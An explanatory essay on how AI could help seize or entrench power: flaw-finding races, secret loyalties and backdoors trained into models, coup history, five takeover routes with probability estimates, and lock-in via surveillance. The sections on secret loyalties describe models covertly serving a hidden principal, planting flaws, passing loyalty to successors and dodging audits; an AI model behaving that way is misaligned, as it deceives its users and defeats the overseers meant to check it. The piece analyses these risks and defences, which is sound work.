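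Conspiracy theories spread online before the official explanations were complete, even though the country was not in a constitutional crisis. During a disputed election, a president could blame an accidental outage on his opponents to justify emergency powers, or describe a deliberate attack as routine maintenance. Officers and judges might have to decide what to do before engineers knew the cause.

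### Who gains when both sides have the same tools

AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. It recently found serious weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the security company Calif used it to help find a bug in Java, which many large companies depend on. But repairs can also cause failures. Clayton said the National Security Agency's outage happened because some systems did not restart properly after the agency installed the PHP repairs.

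Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at repairing them. Attackers also study published repairs to learn what was wrong, which puts anyone who installs them late at risk. How long a system stays exposed depends on which side finds the flaw first and how quickly each side can act:

days exposed = (day the defender finds the flaw + days to repair it) − (day the attacker finds it + days to prepare an attack)

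Suppose that a repair takes 30 days, including testing and installation, and that an attack takes two days to prepare.

| Who gets the better AI | Defender finds the flaw | Attacker finds the flaw | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the same day | Day 0 | Day 0 | 28 |
| Defender 60 days earlier | Day 0 | Day 60 | 0 |
| Attacker 60 days earlier | Day 60 | Day 0 | 88 |

If the attacker and defender get the same tool at the same time, the system in this example is exposed for four weeks, because repairing takes longer than attacking. A defender who gets the tool two months early can finish the repairs in time. Anthropic gave selected organisations roughly that head start with Claude Mythos Preview. AI that wrote repairs instantly would shorten the delay but not remove it, because someone would still have to test and install them.

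When attacker and defender have equally good models, the advantage shifts towards the defender once it has repaired the flaws it found. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the best available model finds the 90 easiest. After the defender repairs those, an attacker with the same model finds nothing new. An attacker whose model finds the 95 easiest can still find five, and one may be enough. A small lead can therefore matter a great deal even against a careful defender. This example assumes that models find flaws in a fixed order. In practice their searches are partly random, so an attacker with the same model would probably find a few that the defender had missed.

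Equal access to AI would not protect everyone equally. A large bank has engineers who can test and install a hundred software fixes in a week, while a small county's election office may have one part-time technician. A plotter could target the organizations least able to keep up with the fixes.

### Software that comes with a proof

Some methods can protect software even from an attacker with a better model. Programmers can write a mathematical proof that a program has a security property, and a computer can then check every step. Experts did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, but the proof took about 20 person-years. AI could make such proofs practical for far more software if it did most of the writing.

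A proof of this kind rules out a whole class of flaws. If a program provably cannot make a certain memory error, no attacker can find one, however capable the attacker's AI is. But the guarantees are narrow, and one might hold only for a particular family of chips or for inputs up to a set size. A proof also does not protect against a stolen password, a dishonest employee or a danger that nobody thought to include. Very little of the software that modern states use has such a proof.

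### What a secret loyalty is

A state that uses AI to find its flaws has to trust that AI, because a disloyal system could leave some flaws unrepaired. A secret loyalty is a trait that someone deliberately trains into an AI so that it covertly serves a person or organisation other than its apparent user. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls this beneficiary the principal. The principal could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model. Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions would not count as a secret loyalty if, as xAI said, nobody intended it. An army's robots that openly put the president's orders first would not count either, because their loyalty is disclosed.

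Security researchers have long studied a simpler kind of tampering called a backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the attacker decides in advance what will trigger the bad behaviour and what the model will then do. For example, a ministry's AI assistant might approve any contract that contains a certain phrase. An assistant with a broad secret loyalty to a company's chief executive could instead use its own judgement. If the ministry considered an inquiry into the company, the assistant might write a weak summary of the evidence, even if its developers had not foreseen the inquiry. Some cases fall in between, such as a loyalty that affects only one subject.

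An AI with a secret loyalty serves a principal, whereas an AI that is misaligned by accident has a goal nobody chose. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this difference helps defenders. Relatively few people and governments have both the means and the motive to tamper with a frontier model, so auditors can test how the model behaves when each one's interests are at stake. Models from rival companies are also unlikely to serve the same principal, though they could easily share an accidental fault.

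In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider simple backdoors already feasible but think current models lack the intelligence and awareness to pursue a principal's interests across many situations. They believe models may gain these abilities soon. They worry less about general political bias, because ordinary tests can detect it fairly easily. Narrow secret loyalties are harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who see only a model's answers usually miss them, while inspecting the training data works better.

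### Successors and single suppliers

Secret loyalties would become more dangerous once AI did most of the work of building new AI. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which obedient AI replaces a company's engineers. The first secretly loyal generation could then pass its loyalty on to its successors, some of which could eventually run military systems. The chief executive would have to give the order only once, and no other human would need to know.

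Each new generation also gives auditors another chance to notice. If they have a 30% chance of detecting the loyalty in each of five generations, the chance that it survives all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. But if the company also leaves the auditing to its own AI, the auditors may share the loyalty. If that cuts the chance of detection to 5% per generation, the loyalty has a 77% chance of surviving. Faster progress would make this worse by leaving people less time to examine each model. The executive would have a problem too, because the loyalty might weaken or change as one generation trained the next.

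Relying on one AI supplier is risky for the same reason as relying on one cloud provider. If every ministry uses one company's model, a single act of tampering affects tax decisions, intelligence reports and military planning together, and officials have no independent system to check its answers against. Buying from several companies would reduce this risk. Governments already rely on AI a good deal. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. The potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023.

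In one hypothetical case, set in 2028, AI writes nearly all new software and a foreign intelligence service has tampered with a leading coding model. The model adds flaws that look like ordinary mistakes, and banks, military contractors and government agencies install the flawed software. The developer discovers the problem nine months later. By then nobody can tell which code is safe, so the country has to rewrite years of work. A coding model could also be secretly loyal to a domestic plotter, who could gain the same access and wait for a political crisis to use it.

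Machine-checked proofs would also help here. A small, separate program checks each proof, so a ministry can rely on the result without trusting the AI that wrote the proof. The ministry would still need people who could read the proved statement and confirm that it covered the dangers the ministry cared about.

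## Routes to seizing a government, and how likely they are

Disabled networks and secretly loyal AI could help someone take over a government, but he would still need soldiers, officials and judges to treat him as its ruler. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader removes the limits on his power, often over several years. Both kinds of coup happened many times before AI, and their history shows which obstacles AI would have to overcome.

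### How soldiers choose a side

In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) treats a military coup as a coordination problem because soldiers try to join the side they think will win and rarely want to fight one another. An army can therefore defend a president it hates, or abandon one it likes, because each officer expects the rest to do the same.

Suppose a colonel would gain 1 by joining a successful coup and lose 10 by joining a failed one. If he stayed loyal, he would lose 4 if the coup succeeded and nothing if it failed. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, he should join when

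p − 10(1 − p) > −4p

which is true when p is above two-thirds. Disliking the president would lower that threshold somewhat, but a colonel who gave the coup only an even chance might still stay loyal to a president he despised.

Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes two common methods from Singh's book. Plotters capture a radio station and convincingly announce that the senior generals support them, or they gather the commanders and tell them that everyone present has agreed. If nobody objects, each commander has another reason to believe that the others have agreed.

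Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could take power even if most of the rest preferred the government, as long as the loyal soldiers did not know how many others felt the same way. A government can defend itself by letting loyal soldiers know that many others are loyal too. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers because President Charles de Gaulle was preparing to give up Algeria. De Gaulle went on radio and television and ordered soldiers not to obey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many units refused to cooperate with the coup, and it collapsed within days.

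Singh counted 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about nine a year, and half of them failed. The leader's rank made a large difference to whether a coup succeeded. Singh studied ten coups in Ghana between 1967 and 1981, led variously by top commanders, middle-ranking officers and ordinary soldiers. Top commanders succeed most often because they can call meetings and give orders, while mutinous soldiers have to convince the army that a small armed group is now in charge.

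Winning over the army may still not be enough. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many people were unhappy with it. The country could not function well without their cooperation, but a ruler with enough capable AI might not need it.

### Why established democracies rarely have military coups

Davidson and colleagues cite research showing that coups are rare in stable democracies and tend to happen in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990) that coups were much more likely in poor countries and in countries that had recently had one. Between 2020 and 2023, soldiers took power in Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, none of which was a long-established democracy.

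Singh's theory suggests why. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect other soldiers to be too. If the colonel in the example gave a coup a 1% chance, he would expect to lose almost 10 by joining and almost nothing by staying loyal. Nearly every officer would make the same calculation, so the coup would fail, as they expected. This protection depends largely on what soldiers believe about one another, so a coup that nearly succeeded could weaken it.

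In *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2015), Svolik found that democracies become much safer from military coups as they age, but not from takeovers by their own elected leaders. Davidson makes the same distinction and gives Hungary and Venezuela as examples of leaders gradually removing checks on their power.

Hugo Chávez tried both methods in Venezuela. As a lieutenant colonel, he led a military coup in February 1992 that failed within a day, and he went to prison. In 1998 he won the presidency in an election. The country adopted a new constitution the next year, and in 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, which let them fill the new seats. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades before Chávez, but by 2020, under his successor Nicolás Maduro, observers widely regarded it as authoritarian.

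### Five routes compared

AI could help with either kind of coup, and might also let a company or a foreign government take control. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | What must go right | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A head of government removes checks from within | Courts, legislature and press lose their independence before voters or officials can react | Judges, legislators, voters, officials and soldiers |
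| Someone takes control of automated armed forces | Enough machines obey one person, and the remaining troops stay out | Officers, legislators, engineers and maintenance crews |
| A company acts against its own state | Its AI pulls far ahead, and the government notices too late or depends on it too much | The government, employees and suppliers of chips and computing |
| A head of government allies with a leading company | The partners trust each other and the courts go along | Courts, legislators, rival companies and either partner |
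| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI | It gets enough chips and gains a lead large enough to overcome nuclear-armed rivals | The democracies, their chip suppliers and rivals within the regime |

These routes overlap. For example, a president could ally with a company to obtain automated forces. Plotters also don't need to plan a takeover from the start. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible ones begin by wanting much less power. An executive might want to beat a competitor, or a president might want to get a law past a stubborn legislature, and each success would make the next step easier.

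### A head of government who removes the checks

In the early stages of seizing power, a head of government's legal authority is a great advantage. Officials normally have to obey him, and he can appoint supporters to many posts. But he usually needs many people to take part. As Davidson points out, a leader who wants to weaken a court has to give supporters a justification they can believe in, and they may refuse to go further than it allows.

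Two presidents who tried to take power quickly had opposite results. In April 1992, Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress with the army's support, and he stayed in office for eight more years. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. But 190 of its 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

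The South Korean legislators needed 151 votes, so the vote would have failed if the troops had kept out another 40 members. The court noted that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which helped the members vote in time. A president with obedient machines at every entrance would not have had that problem, although many South Koreans would still have opposed him.

AI could also give a president an advantage over his opponents long before a crisis. Davidson imagines an executive branch that keeps very capable AI to itself, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. The president's lawyers could search all of the law for unused powers, and his strategists could prepare a response to each move the courts or the opposition might make. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that leaders could use AI for surveillance and law enforcement against potential challengers.

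Elections remain a serious obstacle. Poland's Law and Justice party spent eight years increasing its control over the courts and public television, but lost its majority in 2023 and left office. A leader who moves slowly enough to avoid alarming people has to keep winning elections, while moving quickly gives judges, officers and voters a clear reason to act together against the leader. AI would help most if it let the leader move quickly without their cooperation.

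### Control of automated armed forces

Weapons that can attack without a further human decision have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radar and dives into it. In Ukraine, both armies have used drones that lock onto a target and finish the attack even if jamming cuts the pilot's connection. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 allowed autonomous weapons as long as people could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It did not require a person to approve each shot.

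The US military also uses AI to help officers find and select targets. Its Maven system, built mainly by the company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. If 50 officers worked in parallel, each could have spent over an hour per target, and planners may have approved some targets before the war began.

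One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

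Maven speeds up the choice of targets, but people still plan the missions, load the bombs and fly many of the aircraft. It is a long way from an army that could take over a country by itself. A coup also requires different abilities from an air war, because the plotters have to occupy ministries, guard prisoners and control crowds without destroying the city they want to govern. Machines in service in 2026 can do little of this without people.

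A plotter might not need to wait for a fully automated army. Davidson argues that having 10% of military AI systems loyal to the plotter could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming robots to stay out of politics would therefore help whoever moved first, even though it sounds cautious. Robots trained to defend the legislature would be better protection, though someone would have to decide in advance which of its orders they should obey.

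Automated forces would also change Singh's coordination problem. The colonel in the example waits until he thinks a coup has a two-thirds chance of success, so a plotter has to persuade him. A robot that follows one commander's orders would obey regardless of who seemed likely to win. Once such robots had taken the main buildings, the coup would look successful to human soldiers, and many might then join it. But robots that reliably defended the constitution would not change sides because of a false radio announcement.

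Several groups could prevent a takeover using military robots. Legislators approve military budgets, officers write the requirements for new weapons, and engineers test them. Robots also need power, spare parts and ammunition, so maintenance crews could stop a takeover that lasted weeks more easily than one that lasted a night. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone could also hack into robots the army already owned, or develop new weapons using AI systems instead of employees who might warn the public. New weapons would still need factories, which are harder to hide than software.

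### A company against its own state

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how a leading AI company might become stronger than its own government. If automated research turned a lead of a few months into a huge one, public institutions and rival AI might both be unable to defend against the leader's systems. Everyone might then have to rely on the leader's AI for protection from that same AI, a situation Cotra illustrates with Claude.

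The company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the army and police, who would depend on it completely and might not know if it served the chief executive instead. But many officials would have a chance to examine the AI. To avoid that, the company could keep its best AI secret and use it to develop weapons that threatened the armed forces. It would then have to build an arsenal in a country whose government could send soldiers to its data centres.

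There is no good historical precedent for a company overthrowing the government of the powerful country where it is based. The British East India Company came closest to having the means. In the early nineteenth century it had an army of over 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India, but Parliament steadily increased control over the company and took away its territories in 1858. The company's army was also on another continent, while an AI company's most important assets would be within reach of its own government's police.

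A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch controlling which models developers release and what aims developers train into them. Cotra's case depends heavily on how quickly a company could pull ahead. A government that took a year to understand what was happening could still stop a company that needed three years. It might fail to stop one that needed three months, especially if copies of the company's AI were advising it on the subject.

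### A head of government allied with a company

If the president and the leading AI company worked together, each could remove the other's biggest obstacle. The company would supply AI that courts and opposition parties did not have, and the president would supply legal authority and protection from regulators. Outsiders would also have trouble telling a plot from ordinary cooperation, because governments have good reasons to buy the best AI and to keep some uses of it secret.

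The US government and the AI industry grew closer in some respects in September 2026. On September 29, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This oversight is weak, but it is not evidence of a plan to seize power. The government was also not allied with the whole industry, since it was fighting Anthropic in court at the time.

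The partners would have reason to distrust each other. A president would worry that the company had kept control of the AI it gave him, and the company's chief executive would worry that the president could nationalise the company once he had what he needed. Each might therefore keep some protection against the other, such as independent engineers or a separate source of computing power. These precautions would bring more people into the plan, and any of them could reveal it.

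Rivalry between presidents and executives does not necessarily protect anyone else. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could", according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He has an interest in saying so, because his company would lose its independence to such a government. But the South Korean and Venezuelan cases support his main point, since an elected government can also try to escape its limits.

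### An autocracy that overtakes the democracies

An autocrat can skip some steps that would be difficult for a democratic leader, because he has already weakened the courts and the press. He may not need a coup at all. China is the country most likely to take this route, and its Communist Party's top committee has seven members. If China gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to dominate other countries, fewer than 25 people could make the most important decisions for the whole world.

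But it would be hard for China to gain that lead. Its best downloadable models are still some months behind the leading American ones, and the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Chinese developers also release many of their models for anyone to use, which they would have to stop doing if the government wanted to keep a lead to itself.

Other states would have time to respond unless the lead grew very quickly. The United States, Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and while those weapons worked, no conventional advantage would let China safely coerce them. A lead in AI might eventually help China find their submarines, disable their command systems or build better missile defences. China's economy could also outgrow the others until those countries had to accept its terms. Each of these would be a large achievement beyond building the best AI.

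The ruler would also face the usual dangers at home. Generals or officials who expected him to replace them with AI might try to remove him first. Their coup could prevent one person from taking control, but it might put a different small group in charge of the same AI.

### Forethought's estimates

On November 26, 2026, nonplus published estimates in Forethought's newsletter of how likely the main routes are. The estimated overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future is about 23%, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and AI reliably does what its controllers intend. Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy that pulls ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader who works with a top AI company.

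Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, though that is still more than a third of the 23% total. The figure is low mainly because a company's own government would probably notice its growing strength and could step in. That check does not apply when the head of government is the company's partner, so company leaders probably play an important part in more of the 23% than the 8% suggests.

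The numbers come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitive estimates. Such a model is useful for checking that the guesses are consistent, but it cannot make the result more accurate than the guesses, and there is no record of similar events to test them against. The post therefore gives wide ranges.

Small differences in judgement matter a lot when a route has several steps. Suppose a route has six steps, and each has the same chance of happening if the earlier ones did.

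| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 70% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.6% |

Nobody can reliably tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance for something that has never happened, but here using 70% instead of 80% more than halves the estimate. Forecasters can also make an estimate too high by leaving out a step, or make the total too low by leaving out a whole route. Another common mistake is to treat the steps as independent. A president who has already defeated the courts will probably find it easier to control the army, so the estimate for that step should be higher than it would be for a president chosen at random.

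Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine arguments with this structure in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and decline to give a probability. They stress that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. For example, the AI break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that agents can enter other organisations' computers, but poor evidence that a plotter could command an army for long enough to replace a government.

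The conditions also change what the 23% means. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment if it does. The chance that both conditions hold and a few people take control is then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. The second condition could exclude a lot, given the roughly even odds of an AI takeover that Christiano sees if development is rushed. The 9% also leaves out dictators with weaker AI, and plotters who take power for a while with AI they cannot fully control.

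The 23% figure is also not the probability of a coup, because a person who seized one government would still have to become strong enough to control the future of the whole world. If a coup in the United States had a one in four chance of leading to that outcome, a 5% chance of the outcome by this route would imply a 20% chance of the coup. Coups in less powerful countries would rarely lead to it, although they could be disastrous for people living there.

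The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the totals, because people can examine the reason behind it. Nonplus rates companies lower because governments can see them coming, but Cotra worries about a company that moves too quickly for this to help. The ranking would change if AI progress became much faster. The 8% is more likely to be too high if a government inspects the leading developers closely, and more likely to be too low if models are kept secret or automated research speeds up.

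### Slow adoption and working institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would object to the starting assumptions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish what an AI system can do from the power people choose to give it.

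If they are right, the automated-army route becomes much less likely in the near future. Suppose an army takes ten years to replace most of its soldiers after AI becomes capable enough, and the leading developer's rivals are three months behind. The rivals would have equally capable AI long before the army depended on it, and legislators would have ten budgets to object to. The company route would also become less likely, because a developer that took years to turn its AI into weapons or industrial strength would give its government plenty of warning.

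An essay in Breakthrough Journal from November 2026 takes a similar view. It argues that people should examine the actual paths to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind risk estimates that only seem precise. That is a fair criticism of a figure like 23%. The essay also argues that new risks and their remedies are usually less novel than people admit. But it mainly disputes the idea that AI will act against people on its own. It accepts that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI as a tool, which is the danger in all five routes.

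The most likely routes in Forethought's list also resemble old risks. Elected leaders have long been removing checks on their power, and Narayanan and Kapoor include democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the dangers of AI. So they disagree with Forethought mostly about how fast and how far such leaders could go. A president whose AI was only a moderately useful tool would still need many people to help him, as Chávez did.

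The speed of adoption is uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the writer Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of office and other knowledge jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. He agrees that adoption is very hard, but notes that the personal computer took only about 20 years to spread to most jobs, and that AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure.

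Militaries can adopt new technology slowly or quickly. The US Air Force still flies B-52 bombers built before 1963. Ukraine had few small attack drones when Russia invaded in 2022, but its government says it made about two million drones of all kinds in 2024. War removes many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on, and a country that feared defeat might give AI control over weapons well before its engineers considered that safe.

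Slow adoption of AI also protects a democracy only if it is slow for everyone. A president could introduce AI throughout the executive branch by order while courts waited for new rules and legislators argued over money for staff. The executive could become far more capable than the other branches even while adoption across the country looked reassuringly slow on average. Judges who took a month to study a case would have to review decisions by the president's AI, which could make thousands a day.

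## How long such rule could last and what harm it could do

Dictators who get through their first years are hard to remove even without AI. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined autocrats, excluding monarchs, who were in office between 1992 and 2019. Those who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years stayed in power for a median of 30 years in total.

Lock-in, in which a regime or set of values becomes practically impossible to change, would take far more than a long reign. Suppose five separate dangers each have a 1% chance of ending a regime in any given year. The regime then has an even chance of lasting about 14 years. If AI removed four of the five, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the total risk would have to fall to

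ln 2 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0007

or 0.07% a year. AI that solved most of a dictator's problems could therefore produce a very long dictatorship that still fell in the end.

### What has ended dictatorships

| What ends the regime | How AI might prevent it | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | AI carries on his policies, or better medicine keeps him alive | The AI keeps to his aims when he can no longer correct it, or medicine defeats ageing |
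| His supporters split | AI does their jobs and watches those who remain | No official or engineer can switch it off or retrain it |
| The public revolts | AI finds the organisers early, and machines control the crowds | The machines obey, and the economy can run without the rebels' work |
| The economy fails | AI does most of the work and reports problems accurately | The ruler listens to bad news |
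| A foreign rival defeats it | A lead in AI gives the regime a stronger army and economy | Rivals cannot copy the technology or deter the regime with nuclear weapons |

Death is the most common way for long-serving autocrats to leave office. Among those who had ruled for at least 20 years, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 31% died in office, 24% fell to a revolt and 10% fell to a coup. But the regime usually outlives the ruler. ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns* describes the same researchers' study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived the following year in 87% of those cases, compared with 43% when autocrats left in other ways. Good Authority reports that coups occurred in 6% of the years in which a dictator died and 32% of the years in which one left by other means. Part of the difference arises because a ruler who stays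 in power until death probably had a secure regime to begin with.

The risk that a regime will fall when its ruler dies still adds up over several rulers. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) puts the survival rate after a leader's death at about 80% for personalist dictatorships, in which one leader holds most of the power. If that rate held for every death, the chance of a regime surviving five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%.

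A regime can also survive while giving up its founder's aims. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers this the weak point of totalitarian governments, which try to remake people as well as rule them. He describes how Nikita Khrushchev kept Stalin's party in power but released most of its slave labourers, and how Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's death.

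Dictators have good reason not to prepare for their own deaths, because a chosen heir can become a rival. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 but kept control behind the scenes. During the protests of January 2022, Tokayev forced him out. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him. An AI would solve this problem if it had no ambitions while the ruler was alive and carried out his wishes after his death.

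Coups become less likely the longer a dictator rules, but his supporters still matter because revolts often succeed when the security forces decline to protect him. Automated police could therefore protect him from both his officers and the public.

Economic failure is less dangerous to a dictator than it seems. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that it loosened when conditions were better. Bad information also weakens dictatorships, because officials are afraid to report problems. AI could report them, but a ruler might not listen. In 1941, Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade.

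Even when a regime falls, people may not become free. Geddes, Wright and Frantz report in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that about half of autocratic regimes that fall are followed by another autocracy. A group that overthrew an automated dictatorship would inherit its obedient army and police, and would be tempted to keep them.

### What surveillance achieves

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants to watch 16 million people. AI could monitor conversations with far fewer people. Suppose a person speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, and a cheap model can read a million tokens for 10 cents. Reading everything that person says would cost about 77 cents a year, or $77 million a year for a country of 100 million. Recording and transcribing the speech would add to the cost.

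Finding the right people is harder. Suppose 10,000 of those 100 million people are plotting against the government, and the system flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,900 plotters and almost a million innocent people, so only about one in 100 people flagged would be a plotter. AI agents could investigate each case further, or the government could punish everyone flagged.

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform shows how a government can accept that kind of error. The platform combines data on residents of Xinjiang and flags people for the police. According to documents the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, it flagged about 24,000 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to what they called education and training. Moscow police have used the Sfera facial recognition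 system in the metro to find protesters. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

Sania and colleagues included both systems in a comparison that also covered American number-plate readers and British facial recognition vans. They found that the people operating such systems often failed to follow the rules meant to keep humans in charge. Dividing a system among many agencies and companies did not necessarily make it safer, because responsibility was shared so widely that nobody had to answer for misuse. The researchers examined how governments build and run these systems but did not assess how much dissent the systems prevent.

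In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the technology reduced later unrest. Good weather makes protests more likely, but it had less of this effect in places that had bought more of the technology.

Surveillance did not stop people in several Chinese cities from protesting against COVID-19 restrictions in November 2022. Police used phone data and cameras to trace participants afterwards, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Surveillance seems to have been better at preventing a lasting opposition movement than a sudden protest about something that affected nearly everyone.

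Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so ordinary citizens were less of a danger to it than party members who privately doubted the system and might one day lead it. Caplan thought that brain scans might eventually identify these doubters. AI that read every official's messages could identify some of them sooner, but it might still have missed Mikhail Gorbachev. His reforms went much further than he seems to have planned when he took office, and surveillance cannot detect opinions that an official does not yet hold.

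### From stable totalitarianism to lock-in

The main totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last long, but Caplan attributes this partly to luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he lost a war. The Soviet Union might have survived if its leaders had considered only hardliners for the top job in 1985.

Caplan expects such regimes to weaken mainly because they have freer neighbours. Officials who see that people abroad are richer and happier lose faith in their own system. A regime can cut off contact, as North Korea has, but then it learns less and falls behind. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because its officials would have nothing to compare it with and no one could overtake it if it stopped developing.

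He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows how much he thinks preventing permanent tyranny depends on rival countries. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that no totalitarian state has come close to the dominance this would require.

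Later writers argued that AI could make a regime last far longer than Caplan's 1,000 years. Holden Karnofsky suggested that some societies could be stable for billions of years, but conceded in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* that his case was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report. He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman made the argument in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022).

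They begin with how a ruler could preserve his aims. He could leave detailed instructions, records of his decisions and an AI trained to judge as he would. Unlike a human heir's memory, digital records can be copied exactly, and a computer can repair damage by comparing copies. Suppose a given piece of the record has a 0.1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the regime keeps three copies and corrects them each year by majority vote, the piece is lost only if at least two copies fail:

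3 × 0.001² ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about one in 100 million.

The regime would then need AI systems to apply and enforce these aims. It could compare a newer system's decisions with those of a stored original and replace the newer system if it had begun to drift. AI police and soldiers could prevent rebellion without aging, changing their minds or wanting power for themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless something outside it intervened or the aims called for change. They argue that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

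### Whether a ruler's aims would survive

The argument assumes that researchers have solved alignment. Keeping several copies of an AI protects against random damage, but if training gave the AI a slightly wrong idea of what the ruler wanted, every copy would share that idea and vote for it. The stored original would have the same error, so it would not help. After the ruler died, nobody would have the authority to say that the AI was wrong.

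People can come to interpret the same words differently. The US Constitution has promised "equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court allowed racial segregation under that clause in 1896 and ruled against it in public schools in 1954, though the wording had not changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe preserving the AI that interprets a text along with the text itself, whereas a court cannot preserve its judges. But an AI trained in 2035 might have to learn a great deal to understand a dispute in 2335, and what it learned might change its judgement.

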